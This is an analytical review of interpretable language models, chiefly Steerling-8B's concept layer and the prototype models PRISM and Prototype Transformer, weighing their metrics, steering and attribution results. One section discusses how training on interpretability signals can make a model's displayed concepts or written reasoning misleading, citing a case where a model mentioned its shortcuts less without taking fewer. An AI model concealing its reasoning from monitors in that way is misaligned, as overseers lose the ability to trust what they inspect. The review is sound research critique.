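Mistral also graded the labels from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the text). The original tags averaged 3.62 and the concepts derived from them 3.50, but the annotator's labels for unseen chunks averaged 2.94. Steerling-8B learned from this last kind of label. Madsen and colleagues count a grade of 2 as a success, although their instructions to Mistral define it as a weak or tangential connection. People graded small samples of the tags and concepts about 0.4 points higher than Mistral did.

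A language model can give a fluent name to a group of tags that has no clear meaning. To check for this, the researchers picked 100 concepts from different subject areas and listed the words that were unusually common in chunks with each label. Nine people saw only these words, suggested a name for each list, and rated how clearly the words formed a single concept. They gave 55% of the lists a 4 or 5 out of 5, and 17% a 1 or 2.

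Eight participants then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names that people had written in the first round averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from related concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers chose them, so participants weren't giving high ratings to every plausible name.

This is good evidence that Atlas gives sensible names to lists of words. But the words came from the annotated corpus, and the study didn't involve Steerling-8B's units. A unit could have a sensible name and still respond to something other than what the name describes, or promote unrelated words.

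### Four measures and their trend with scale

The four measures that Madsen and colleagues applied to the models themselves are:

- **Concept loss:** the penalty for wrong concept predictions on unseen text, treating the annotator's labels as the truth. Lower is better.
- **Independence loss:** how strongly the known concepts' part of the hidden state varies together with the unknown concepts' part. Lower is better.
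- **Concept contribution:** the share of a token's score that comes from known and unknown concepts instead of the residual. Higher is better.
- **Known concept alignment:** how well a concept's name matches the tokens that its vector promotes most. Mistral rates the match from 1 to 5 for a random sample of concepts. Higher is better.

They computed these for the small models from their compute experiment and fitted a curve to each measure $m$:

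$$m(C) = e \pm A\,C^{-\beta},$$

where $C$ is training compute and $e$ is the limit that the measure approaches. All four improved with compute, in both left-to-right and diffusion models. The curves explained between 49% and 75% of the variation among models. A second fit, which treats the number of parameters and the amount of data separately, explained 62% to 94%. It suggests that larger models mainly improve the concept and independence losses, while more data mainly improves alignment.

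The table shows what each fit to the small diffusion models predicted for Steerling-8B, with the share of variation explained in brackets.

| Measure | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size and data | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 (65%) | 0.002 (89%) | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 2.157 (75%) | 0.624 (94%) | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 (50%) | 0.844 (88%) | 0.876 |
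| Known concept alignment | 3.870 (64%) | 3.967 (93%) | 3.770 |

Madsen and colleagues emphasize the first column, where three predictions are close and the independence loss is better than predicted. The second fit describes the small models much more accurately, but the independence loss is 2.5 times what it predicts. This fit also estimates that concept contribution levels off at 0.864, with a 90% interval from 0.852 to 0.882. Steerling-8B is already in that range, so the fit gives no reason to expect that a larger model would rely more on its concepts.

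Whether concept detection improves with scale also depends on how it is measured. In their December 2025 post about scaling to 8 billion parameters, Ismail and colleagues compared three model sizes and found that detection stayed flat, as did the concentration of each concept's effect on its ten strongest tokens. They considered this a good result because a larger network has more capacity to bypass a concept layer. Independence improved with size in this comparison too, but here it was measured by the overlap between the concepts and the residual.

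### The named concepts' share of the output

Concept contribution comes closest to measuring whether the readable part determines the output. For token $y$ it is

$$\frac{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y|}{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|},$$

where $\hat{k}$, $\hat{u}$ and $\varepsilon$ are the known part, the unknown part and the residual, and $W_y$ is the token's output vector. Steerling-8B's value of 0.876 therefore doesn't mean that named concepts account for 87.6% of its output. If known concepts supplied 70%, unknown concepts 18% and the residual 12%, the contribution would be 0.88. It would also be 0.88 if known concepts supplied 10% and unknown concepts 78%.

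Guide Labs' release post gives a figure of "over 84%", which also combines the two kinds of concept, so neither figure gives the named concepts' share. Anyone with the model could calculate that share with a notebook Guide Labs released, which divides each predicted token's score into known, unknown and residual parts.

The unknown concepts could well supply a large part of the total. Up to 128 of them contribute at each position, compared with 32 known concepts, and giving them more freedom in a smaller model raised concept contribution by about ten points.

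People can interpret some of the unknown concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes one for British spellings, one for "you" in six languages and one for broken Unicode characters. On the company's own coherence score, most unknown concepts fell between 0.20 and 0.30 and most known ones between 0.35 and 0.45, though a language model rated both groups as about equally crisp. But researchers have to name the unknown concepts by looking at the tokens they promote, much as they would interpret the parts of an ordinary network, because the meaning isn't built in.

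The formula also counts contributions that cancel out. Suppose the known concepts add 4 to a token's score, the unknown concepts subtract 4 and the residual adds 2. The final score equals the residual's contribution, yet the formula puts the concepts' share at 80%. It also counts any amount that the concepts add equally to every token's score, even though this doesn't change the model's choice.

Debot and Marra's Sidechannel Independence Score would avoid both problems. It counts the predictions that stay the same when the side channel's values are replaced. Guide Labs ran a similar test by removing the residual, but testing the named concepts would require replacing the unknown concepts as well.

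### What the other measures leave open

A concept loss of 0.002 looks excellent, but it is an average over 33,732 labels, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. A useful comparison is a model that ignores the text and gives every concept the same probability $p$, equal to the average frequency of a label. Its expected loss is

$$-p \ln p - (1 - p)\ln(1 - p).$$

Mistral graded 4.93 million of the annotator's labels on about 597,000 chunks. If those were all the labels, each chunk had about eight, which makes $p$ about 0.00025. The loss is then 0.0023, which also rounds to 0.002. With 10 to 15 labels per chunk, the range that Madsen and colleagues give for the original tags, the loss would be 0.0027 to 0.0039. This calculation is rough, and they don't make it themselves. It implies that the reported loss, to three decimal places, can't show that Steerling-8B detects concepts well,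 though the calculation doesn't show that the model detects them badly.

The release post has better evidence. Guide Labs reports an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts, where AUC is the chance of ranking a present concept above an absent one. That is far better than guessing, but each chunk has about 33,700 absent concepts. If the AUC were 96.2% within each chunk, an average of nearly 1,300 absent concepts would still rank above a present one. A few present concepts ranked very low could account for most of that average, and the annotator may have missed some concepts that were counted as absent.

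The independence loss detects only linear relationships. For example, if $x$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then $x$ and $x^2$ have no linear correlation, even though $x$ completely determines $x^2$. Madsen and colleagues argue that a linear test is appropriate because the output layer is also linear. A linear test is reasonable for checking whether the two parts' contributions overlap on average, but it doesn't show that the unknown concepts contain no information about the named ones.

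The loss also depends on the length of the vectors. If training doubled the length of both the known and unknown parts without changing how much they overlap, the loss would be 16 times as high. A rise in the loss can therefore come from longer concept vectors, more overlap or both.

Alignment measures which words a concept promotes but doesn't test when the concept is active. A "state elections" unit could promote "ballot" and "governor" but switch on during football reports. Another concern is that Mistral named nearly all the concepts and then judged whether the tokens matched those names. Madsen and colleagues also later trained Steerling-8B to respond to steering, and one of the losses they added rewards the model for predicting words typical of a concept whenever they inject that concept's vector. Their statement that no training objective directly rewards alignment stopped being true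 of Steerling-8B at that stage.

The measures would also miss leakage. A "sports" unit that carries hidden information about gender, their own example of the problem, could score well on all four.

### What happened during the long run

Measurements taken during Steerling-8B's main training run of 1.2 trillion tokens are less encouraging than the scaling curves, which compare finished models of different sizes. Concept loss fell early, then slowly rose by a small amount. Alignment peaked near 4 in the first third of the run and ended at 3.73. Independence loss stayed low for about two-thirds of the run, then climbed to about 2.7 before ending at 1.907. Only concept contribution improved, from 0.62 to 0.85, and that measure includes the unknown concepts.

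Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise in independence loss to hiding more and more of each text during training and replacing true concepts with the model's own predictions more often. They suggest that, with less text and less correct information about concepts, the known and unknown parts came to hold overlapping information. Their trials on smaller models had not shown this effect, so small experiments may not reveal how a concept layer behaves in a long training run.

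Their evidence is that the schedules and the measure changed over the same period, which doesn't establish the cause. The use of true known concepts had already reached its minimum halfway through the run, well before the loss rose sharply. In the next stage of training they phased out true concepts completely, and the loss fell. Heavy masking fits the timing better than the reduced use of true concepts does. Larger concept vectors could also explain some of the rise, since the concepts' contribution to the output was growing at the same time.

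That next stage, which they call mid-training, lasted 150 billion tokens and included several fixes. They resumed hiding an evenly varied share of the text. They also changed the independence penalty, which had stopped influencing the main network once the unknown concepts always supplied their own predictions. The new penalty has two equally weighted terms, one discouraging overlap between the known and unknown concepts and the other discouraging overlap between the known concepts and the residual.

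| Stage | Concept loss | Independence loss | Concept contribution | Known concept alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the main run | 0.002 | 1.907 | 0.851 | 3.73 |
| After mid-training | 0.002 | 1.546 | 0.876 | 3.77 |
| After instruction tuning | 0.002 | 2.863 | 0.893 | 3.81 |

Mid-training reduced the independence loss by 19%. Fine-tuning the model to follow instructions then raised it by 85%, above its peak in the main run, although Madsen and colleagues kept the new penalty in place. They don't know why, but one possibility they suggest is that an assistant's reply may involve quite different concepts from the user's question, whereas neighbouring chunks of an ordinary document tend to share concepts. That could make the concepts in a reply harder to predict.

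The higher contribution and alignment after instruction tuning don't offset this. More of the output came through concepts, named or unnamed, but the two kinds overlapped more, which makes it harder to tell what the named ones did. The instruction-tuned model is also the version that answers users' questions, so people would rely on its explanations most often.

### Steering the model with its own concepts

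If a concept's vector matches its name, adding more of the vector should make the model write about that concept. To steer the model, Madsen and colleagues rescale the vector to a standard length and add a multiple of it to the hidden state at every masked position, starting from a chosen layer. They adjust the multiple for each concept so that the largest effect on any token's score is the same for every concept.

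The test of whether Steerling-8B's concepts kept their meaning used 72 random concepts. Mistral scored each generated text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and on its quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either score is low. For comparison, the test also used prompts that included the concept's name and description.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
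|---|---|---|---|
| After the main run, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After the main run, prompted | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After the main run, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Short mid-training trial, steered | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
| Same trial with steering training, steered | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |
| After full mid-training, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After the main run, steering expressed the concept slightly more strongly than prompting did, but produced much worse text. About a third of the concept units never became active at any steering strength, which the researchers associate with rarer concepts. They attribute both problems to the absence of injected concept vectors during training.

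During mid-training they therefore added four short phases of steering practice, using about 400 million tokens with a concept label on each relevant token. In these phases they injected a concept's vector at the tokens that expressed it. One loss rewarded the model for activating the matching unit:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{respond}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{I}} \log k_{c,t},$$

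where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of positions with an injection and $k_{c,t}$ is the activation of concept $c$ at position $t$. The other loss rewarded it for giving a high probability to words typical of that concept.

The combined score rose from 1.020 to 1.148, but steering practice accounts for only part of the increase. In the short trial, mid-training without steering practice raised the score to 1.088. Practice added another 0.1, mostly by improving the quality of the text. The final score is slightly below the 1.156 achieved by prompting the model before mid-training. Madsen and colleagues don't give a prompting score for the improved model, which might well be higher.

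These results show that the concept vectors point in useful directions, but not that the concept units normally control the output. The concept layer's three parts always add up to the full hidden state, so when the matching unit stays off, an injected vector still reaches the output layer through the unknown concepts or the residual. This may be how some concepts with inactive units still influenced the text.

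Suppressing a concept is more complicated. When the researchers only subtracted the vector for academic publishing, the model became less likely to write about publishing but more likely to write unrelated words that the vector normally suppresses, such as "problem" and "breakpoints". They now subtract the vector from the hidden state and also lower the scores of only the words that the concept promotes. The second step works partly like a word filter, so its success is weak evidence about how the model uses the concept.

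Guide Labs published two other sets of results. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) tested steering on 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and the combined score from 0.029 to 0.997, while quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371. Nguyen describes concept expression as high, but on the technical report's version of the concept scale, even a score of 1 means that the concept is only weakly present.

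Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that changing concept activations reduced the rate of harmful answers from 80% to 29%. An 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on 10,000 corrective examples improved less. The method suppresses the concepts behind a harmful answer and copies in the whole pattern of activations from the sentence "I cannot help with that." The copying step doesn't use concept names and would work even if they were all shuffled. The post gives no figure for how often the altered model refuses harmless requests. Guide Labs acknowledges that it has "only begun to stress-test its reliability".

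### The objection to training on interpretability signals

After Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a post on the forum LessWrong raised a more basic objection. The model's training rewards concept activations for matching labels, which the writer argued could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts it displays have no causal effect on its decisions. The writer called this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it. Once training optimizes such a signal, a good result may no longer be evidence of what the signal was meant to reveal. In October 2026, for example, Google reported that accidentally penalizing shortcuts in a model's written reasoning had made the model mention them less often, but this did not show that the model took fewer shortcuts.

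Guide Labs' publications contain an answer to the post, though they don't reply to it directly. The concept layer lies on the path to the output, so each active concept adds a calculable amount to every token's score. Guide Labs takes this, along with the 84% contribution and the small effect of removing the residual, as evidence that editing a concept changes the model's behaviour. Madsen and colleagues recognize that training could produce accurate concept readings while the residual determined most of the output, and they added losses to prevent this.

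The answer rebuts the claim that the concepts might have no causal effect, but their effect might still be small. The concept loss rewards a unit for being active at the right time, whether or not its vector has much influence on the text. The unknown concepts, like the residual, can have most of that influence instead, and the 84% includes them. In Sun and colleagues' text generators, concept readings were just as accurate in the versions that responded poorly to steering, so this is a practical risk.

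### A test on medical triage

Researchers outside Guide Labs have started to examine the released model. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) diagrams its computation but doesn't test it. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct the model's mistakes using its concepts. They gave the base model 400 patient descriptions and messages, and it detected 51 of the 144 that involved a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction.

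They then tried to correct its answers by setting 20 concept activations to fixed values. For each case, they chose the concepts whose activations differed most between detected and missed hazards of the same type. This method changes the concept units themselves, so it is closer to the intervention that Steerling-8B's breakdown describes than adding vectors in earlier layers is. The table shows the results for the 132 hazards that a physician wrote for the study, with the chosen concepts set to zero, which worked best of the fixed values.

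| Concepts set to zero | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to the hazard | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

The difference between the two rows is not statistically significant (p = 0.84). Using activation levels typical of correctly detected hazards didn't help much either. It corrected 19 missed hazards but lost 24 that the model had detected. By contrast, a steering vector fitted after training to Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model, corrected 19 of its 79 missed hazards and lost 4 of the 65 it had detected.

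The study's design makes it hard to judge how strongly this result counts against the named concepts. The 132 cases cover 18 types of hazard, or about seven cases per type. Picking 20 concepts out of 33,732 from so few examples will mostly select chance differences. Basu and colleagues also describe the whole concept list as medical, but only 8% of it falls under medicine.

Setting randomly chosen concepts to zero should change very little, because Steerling-8B uses at most 32 known concepts at each position and a random selection would rarely include an active one. Yet the model lost 29 of its 47 correct detections. The baseline answers involved random sampling, and Basu and colleagues mention switching it off only for two of the methods they tried on Qwen. Many of the answers may therefore have changed because of sampling rather than the concepts. Repeating the experiment without sampling,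 and with concepts chosen by name, would be a fairer test of whether a doctor could use the concepts to correct the model.

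## Language models built from prototypes

The quality of Steerling-8B's known concepts is limited by the quality of the machine-made labels on its training text. Prototypes need no such labels, because their meaning is supposed to come from the training examples they resemble. Researchers have built two kinds of language model from prototypes. PRISM, which Guide Labs first presented in December 2025, adds prototypes at the end of an ordinary transformer. The Prototype Transformer, from February 2026, uses them in every layer in place of attention, the mechanism that moves information between words.

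### Rebuilding the hidden state

When building PRISM, Ley and Adebayo (2025) rejected ProtoPNet's table of weights between prototypes and outputs because it would be far too large for a full vocabulary. They also found that such a table slows training. On TinyStories, a dataset of simple short stories, a model with the table took up to three times as long to reach the same quality.

PRISM's prototypes are instead vectors of the same length as the transformer's final hidden state $z$, so the ordinary output layer can convert them into token scores. At each position, the model does the following:

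1. It computes the cosine similarity between $z$ and every prototype $p_i$. This is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Negative values become 0.
2. It keeps the highest similarities, written $a_i$, and sets the rest to 0. Most of the models have 8,192 prototypes and keep 256.
3. It adds up the prototypes, weighted by their similarities, to get $\hat z = \sum_i a_i p_i$. The residual $r = z - \hat z$ is whatever this sum misses.

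If $W_y$ is the output vector of token $y$, the token's score is

$$\ell_y = r \cdot W_y + \sum_i a_i\,(p_i \cdot W_y).$$

The products $p_i \cdot W_y$ don't change after training, so each prototype has a fixed list of tokens that it promotes or suppresses. For example, when a small PRISM model had to continue "it can be fixed with a little", one prototype mainly supported "bit", another supported "help" and "work", and another "love" and "care".

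As in Steerling-8B, the residual restores the full hidden state, so the split would be exact for any set of vectors. Cosine similarity also doesn't show how much a prototype contributes, because it ignores the prototype's length. If $z$ is $(4, 3)$ and a prototype is $(3, 0)$, their similarity is 0.8 and the prototype contributes $(2.4, 0)$. If training doubles the prototype to $(6, 0)$, the similarity is still 0.8, but the contribution doubles.

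### A loss in place of projection

PRISM leaves out ProtoPNet's projection step, so its prototypes need not equal any real training example. Ley and colleagues treat each prototype as the centre of a cluster, and use two losses to keep it near the hidden states of real text. For $n$ token positions and $K$ prototypes, PRISM's training adds three terms to the usual penalty for wrong predictions:

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \lVert z_t - \hat z_t\rVert^2, \qquad L_{R_1} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_i \max_t a_{t,i}, \qquad L_{R_2} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \max_i a_{t,i}.$$

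The reconstruction loss $L_{\text{rec}}$ keeps the residual small. $L_{R_1}$ pulls each prototype towards the most similar position in the current batch of text, and $L_{R_2}$ pulls each position towards its most similar prototype. The backbone learns at the same time, so training can also lower these losses by moving the hidden states towards the prototypes.

Two grounding scores measure how well the prototypes match text the model hasn't seen. The prototype score is the average similarity between each prototype and its best match in a long stream of text, and ranges from about 0.94 to 1.00. The token score is the average similarity between each hidden state and its nearest prototype, and ranges from about 0.87 to 0.98.

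Saying "this resembles that training example" now involves two comparisons, one between the new text and the prototype and one between the prototype and the training passage. The 1.6-billion-parameter model with the lowest scores has 0.865 for tokens and 0.943 for prototypes, which correspond to angles of about 30 and 19 degrees. In the worst case the angles add up, and the similarity between the new text and the passage is only about 0.65. With the best scores, 0.984 and 0.997, it is at least about 0.97. This rough calculation uses averages and applies only to the nearest prototype. The other active prototypes match the new text less closely.

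Inputs with very similar hidden states may not seem alike to people, as the image studies showed. Ley and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of prototype models and did not test PRISM's matches on people. The prototypes in their gallery look sensible, but they were chosen partly because their passages and tokens visibly agreed. For example, one prototype's closest passages include "Arts' educational model also aims to build a sense of", and its top tokens are "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership".

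The model uses its final hidden state to predict the next token, so two passages can have similar states because the same sort of word comes next, even if they are about different things. Ley and Adebayo count about 35% of the prototypes in a 1.6-billion-parameter model as representing word forms and another 20% as representing grammatical patterns. Someone looking for the source of a factual claim would often get passages that only share its grammar.

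### Accuracy at four sizes

Ley and colleagues trained PRISM and ordinary models of the same size on 10 billion tokens each. They used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, for the first four rows below, and a mixture of web text, code and scientific data based on Nemotron-CC for the last. Accuracy is the average over seven multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Size | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, PRISM | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, PRISM | Prototype score | Token score |
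|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 21.5 | 23.6 | 44.2% | 42.9% | 0.994 | 0.954 |
| 350M | 17.8 | 20.2 | 46.2% | 44.9% | 0.983 | 0.891 |
| 760M | 16.2 | 18.4 | 47.4% | 45.2% | 0.980 | 0.869 |
| 1.6B | 15.2 | 16.0 | 48.9% | 49.0% | 0.943 | 0.865 |
| 1.6B, Nemotron mix | 15.5 | 17.9 | 49.7% | 47.3% | 0.957 | 0.888 |

PRISM therefore matches the ordinary model's accuracy or falls short of it by at most 2.4 points. At the largest size, the prototypes make up only 1.7% of the parameters, and training runs at 97% of the normal speed.

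In the fourth row, the perplexity gap from the ordinary model is 5% at 1.6 billion parameters, down from 14% at 760 million, but an earlier run suggests that better settings account for most of the drop. The model in that row has different settings from the smaller ones, with 16,384 prototypes, 32 of them active at a time, and clustering losses at half the weight. Ley and Adebayo had reported an earlier run of the same size, whose parameter count matches 8,192 prototypes. Its loss corresponds to a perplexity of about 17.1, or 12% above the ordinary model.

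The longer runs, of up to 50 billion tokens, were not compared with an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text. On the Nemotron mix, PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to match the accuracy the ordinary model reached after 10 billion. Longer training improved the grounding scores, which reached 0.997 for prototypes and 0.984 for tokens. At a fixed 10 billion tokens, larger models had lower scores on both measures, though the different settings again affect the comparison at 1.6 billion parameters.

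Ley and colleagues report the reconstruction error for these models but not the residual's share of the output. The error fell from 0.087 in the smallest model to 0.062 in the next, and then stayed around 0.06. They don't adjust the error for the length of the hidden state, so it is only a rough guide to how much the residual matters.

### What the prototypes contribute

Experiments on TinyStories show more clearly what the residual does. Ley and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, usually with 1,024 prototypes and 16 active at a time, then removed either the residual or the prototypes from the trained models. They also measured how specific the prototypes were by averaging the correct token's rank on each active prototype's list, weighted by that prototype's contribution. A low average rank means that the prototypes responsible for a token clearly favour it.

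| Setting | Loss (nats) | Prototype score | Added loss without residual | Added loss without prototypes | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clustering losses | 1.244 | 0.179 | 0.61 | 7.92 | 61.6 |
| Standard | 1.251 | 0.987 | 0.64 | 8.08 | 15.4 |
| Standard, 8 active | 1.253 | 0.989 | 0.95 | 7.57 | 5.3 |
| Standard, 64 active | 1.246 | 0.987 | 0.20 | 8.94 | 43.1 |

The prototypes clearly contribute most of the output, but an extra 0.64 nats nearly doubles perplexity, so the residual is more than a small correction. The residual supplies 15% of the output in the standard model by one of the researchers' measures, and 6% by another that counts only contributions that raise the correct token's score.

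The clustering losses make the prototypes resemble real text and respond more specifically, while barely worsening the model's predictions. But the removal test gives nearly the same result without these losses, even though the prototypes are then hardly grounded in real text. A large change in the output when a prototype is removed is therefore not evidence that the prototype stands for training examples.

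The last two rows show that with more active prototypes, the model depends less on the residual, but each prototype is less informative about the word. Most of the larger PRISM models have 256 prototypes active at a time, four times the highest number in this experiment, so their explanations may be long and vague.

A few prototypes also seem to be active almost everywhere. In the standard model, only 26.8% of random pairs of positions share no active prototype, compared with about 78% if the model used all 1,024 prototypes equally often and independently. The figure was 6.6% without clustering losses, so the losses help, but a reader learns little about any one word from a prototype shared by most of the text.

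### Adding prototypes to a finished model

Ley and colleagues also added prototypes to an ordinary TinyStories model after training. Its loss stayed between 1.227 and 1.249, slightly below the 1.251 of the model trained with prototypes from the start. But its prototype score reached at most 0.473, compared with 0.987 for the model trained with prototypes, and prototypes supplied 60% to 72% of the support for the correct token, compared with 94%.

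Training from the start also affected the layers before the prototypes. At layer 10 of 12, the similarity of two hidden states already predicted whether they would share a prototype (AUC 0.718, rising to 0.939 at the end). Similarity was a much weaker predictor in the ordinary model.

The comparison is slightly unfair to adding prototypes after training, because the researchers froze the transformer layers and trained only the output layer, the prototypes and sometimes a small adapter. Retraining the whole network with the clustering losses might have produced better prototypes. The experiment therefore shows that a small addition to a trained model is not enough, but it does not settle whether prototypes must be included from the start of training.

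### Tracing a word to the training data

Ley and Adebayo presented PRISM as a way to identify the training examples a model relies on. Their original method stores the training positions nearest to each prototype. When the model writes a word, the method looks up the passages for the active prototypes and weights them by similarity. This takes no more computation than generating the word, but it finds passages that resemble the prototypes, whether or not those passages influenced the model.

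The 2026 method asks how training on a particular passage would affect a later prediction. For a training position $s$ and a predicted token $q$, its score is

$$S(s, q) = \nabla_P L_q \cdot H^{-1}\, \nabla_P L_s.$$

Here $\nabla_P L_s$ describes how moving the prototypes would change the loss at $s$, and $\nabla_P L_q$ does the same for $q$. The matrix $H$ corrects for the curvature of the loss, including how a change in one prototype affects others. A high score means more training on $s$ should make $q$ more likely. Each training position involves only a few active prototypes, so the system can store a short record of it instead of running the model on the training data again.

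The correction is normally the hard part because the exact $H$ for a large network is far too big to compute. Ley and colleagues prove that the clustering losses affect each prototype separately, and that prototypes interact in $H$ only when they are active together. Stronger clustering makes these interactions relatively less important, so a simple approximation that ignores them loses less accuracy. The proof covers the reconstruction and clustering losses with the active prototypes held fixed, but not the loss for predicting the next word.

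On a 124-million-parameter TinyStories model, searching PRISM's stored records was 470 times as fast as using EK-FAC, a standard method that estimates influence through all of a network's weights. Without the records, PRISM was only about twice as fast as EK-FAC. The version with stored records kept roughly 80% of the passages that the full prototype calculation ranked in its top 5%, which measures agreement between two versions of the same method. PRISM's rankings also overlapped with those of EK-FAC, which the researchers use as a reference, not as ground truth.

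The test used only five contexts, and nobody removed the highest-scoring passages and retrained the model to see whether its predictions changed. Retraining matters because the scoring method lets only the prototypes vary, so it would underrate a passage that taught the backbone to recognize a context but had little effect on the prototypes. Ley and colleagues list retraining studies as future work, along with attribution to whole documents, since PRISM now works one token at a time.

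### Suppressing and reweighting prototypes

Ley and colleagues tried to reduce sexual content in the output of a 1.6-billion-parameter model. They used a keyword list to pick 86 of its 16,384 prototypes, based on the tokens each prototype promotes. At each step, they subtracted five times these prototypes' contributions from the token scores. Across 50,000 pairs of texts, a language model's average rating of sexual content, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.668 to 0.154. Its average rating of writing quality hardly changed (1.010 before, 1.003 after). Subtracting twenty times the contributions made the writing much worse.

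The experiment shows that prototypes can be used to change the output with little effort, but the claim that this removes the influence of particular training data is overstated. Removing a contribution would mean subtracting it once, and the experiment subtracted it five times. The suppression also applies to prototypes outside the active set, so it affects words that those prototypes had not supported. Because the keyword list selected prototypes by their tokens, the method works partly as a word filter, even though it doesn't ban specific words.

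Some of the flagged prototypes concerned gender in general. One had "woman", "girl" and "transgender" among its top tokens, so suppressing it could also make the model avoid harmless writing about women. The test prompts were designed to elicit explicit content, so they would not reveal this. Among the 17,170 pairs in which the unaltered model wrote nothing sexual, the altered model wrote something sexual in 12%.

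PRISM's prototypes can also help with exam questions. For each benchmark, Ley and colleagues fitted a small correction that raises or lowers the contributions of active prototypes. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.7 points over four benchmarks, compared with 0.3 points for features that a sparse autoencoder extracted after training. More than half of the total gain came from one benchmark. The average excludes two-choice questions, which did not improve consistently. The prototypes evidently hold useful information, but people didn't use the prototypes' names or passages to decide on the corrections.

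### Prototypes in place of attention

*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) puts prototypes in a different part of the network. Each layer has 32, and each one controls a channel that carries information from earlier words to later ones.

For every word, a *write gate* compares its vector with the 32 prototypes and divides the word's information among the channels accordingly. Each channel keeps a running average in which older words gradually count for less. A *read gate* then decides how much the current position takes from each channel. If $x_i$ is the vector at position $i$, the output is

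$$y_i = U\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{32} \text{read}_k(x_i)\, m_{k,i}\Big), \qquad m_{k,i} = \frac{\sum_{j<i} \beta_k^{\,i-j}\, \text{write}_k(x_j)\, V(x_j)}{\sum_{j<i} \beta_k^{\,i-j}\, \text{write}_k(x_j)}.$$

$U$ and $V$ are learned linear maps, and $\beta_k$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly a word's weight in channel $k$ decays. At $\beta_k = 0.5$, the weight halves with each further word, while at 0.95 halving takes about 13 or 14 words.

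No loss ties these prototypes to training examples, so they aren't prototypes in the sense of ProtoPNet or PRISM. Yordanov and colleagues expect the prototypes to specialize because a channel that mixes unrelated meanings blurs those meanings together.

The Prototype Transformer models are much smaller than PRISM. The basic version has 12 million parameters. The larger one has 12 layers and twice the width, and was trained on a dataset of 250 million tokens. Its perplexity, where lower is better, was 29.5, compared with 25.8 for an ordinary transformer and 26.5 for Mamba, another alternative to attention. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, it scored 67.6, compared with 71.6 for the ordinary transformer. But the Prototype Transformer's generated texts did better when a small language model judged them.

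The perplexity gap between the prototype model and the ordinary transformer barely changed with scale, going from 15.0% to 14.3%. Longer texts were a bigger problem. In the basic version, increasing the text length from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens slightly worsened perplexity, from 80.7 to 83.0, whereas the ordinary transformer improved. Doubling the width helped more than doubling the number of prototypes, which suggests that the channels are too narrow to carry all the information a long text requires.

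### Names and edits

To name the prototypes, Yordanov and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the ten text passages that most strongly activated each write gate. It proposed a main theme, rated from 1 to 10 how clearly the theme stood apart, and counted unrelated themes. Prototypes averaged 6.5 for clarity, compared with 5.0 for an ordinary transformer's attention heads, at most 5.9 for sparse autoencoder features and 3.2 for randomly chosen passages. Some prototypes had obvious themes, such as "don't" and similar contractions, but the average prototype had 3.9 unrelated themes among its ten passages. The researchers warn that the names are approximations.

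The researchers then switched off individual channels. Without the channel for a "female" prototype, the probability of "women" fell from 3.2% to about 2.7%, a relative drop of 16.6%, in the sentence that had activated the prototype most strongly. In the other four sentences where "women" was a plausible next word, the change was between −2.3% and +3.5%. Switching off a prototype for New Zealand had a more consistent effect, with an average drop of 10% over four sentences.

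Models trained from three random starting points all developed a prototype for COVID-19 or disease, which suggests that such themes emerge reliably. The prototype's effect was less reliable. In one of these models, switching it off lowered the probability of "COVID" by 22% in one sentence and raised it by 27% in another. Yordanov and colleagues call their edits "highly surgical" because perplexity usually changed by less than 1%, but a small side effect is less impressive when the intended effect is also small or goes in the wrong direction.

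Another experiment tested how much the gates determine the output. The researchers changed a sentence slightly, for example by adding a typo, and then made the gates behave as they had for the original. On average, this hardly moved the model's predictions back towards the original ones, which suggests that the gates don't account for most of the model's response to such changes. The effect was larger for changes in punctuation.

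### How much of the computation is visible

PRISM makes the last step of a prediction visible. Apart from the residual, every contribution to a token's score comes from a prototype with a fixed list of tokens and a set of similar training passages. In the largest model, however, 48 ordinary transformer layers determine which prototypes become active, and the prototypes do not show how this happens.

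The Prototype Transformer makes part of every layer visible. All information that passes between words goes through its 32 channels, so a reader can see where a layer sends it and roughly how long it lasts. But the gates that show this route don't show what the information is. Each channel carries a vector of several hundred unlabeled numbers, and ordinary feed-forward layers process the result at each position.

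Suppose both models complete "Abel Tasman named New" with "Zealand". PRISM could show that a prototype for place names supported the word and list passages where similar names occur, but not how the model connected Tasman with the right country. The Prototype Transformer could show that a channel associated with New Zealand was active several layers earlier. To find out whether that channel affected the answer, someone would have to switch it off and rerun the model, whereas PRISM's formula gives a prototype's direct effect on the word without such a test.

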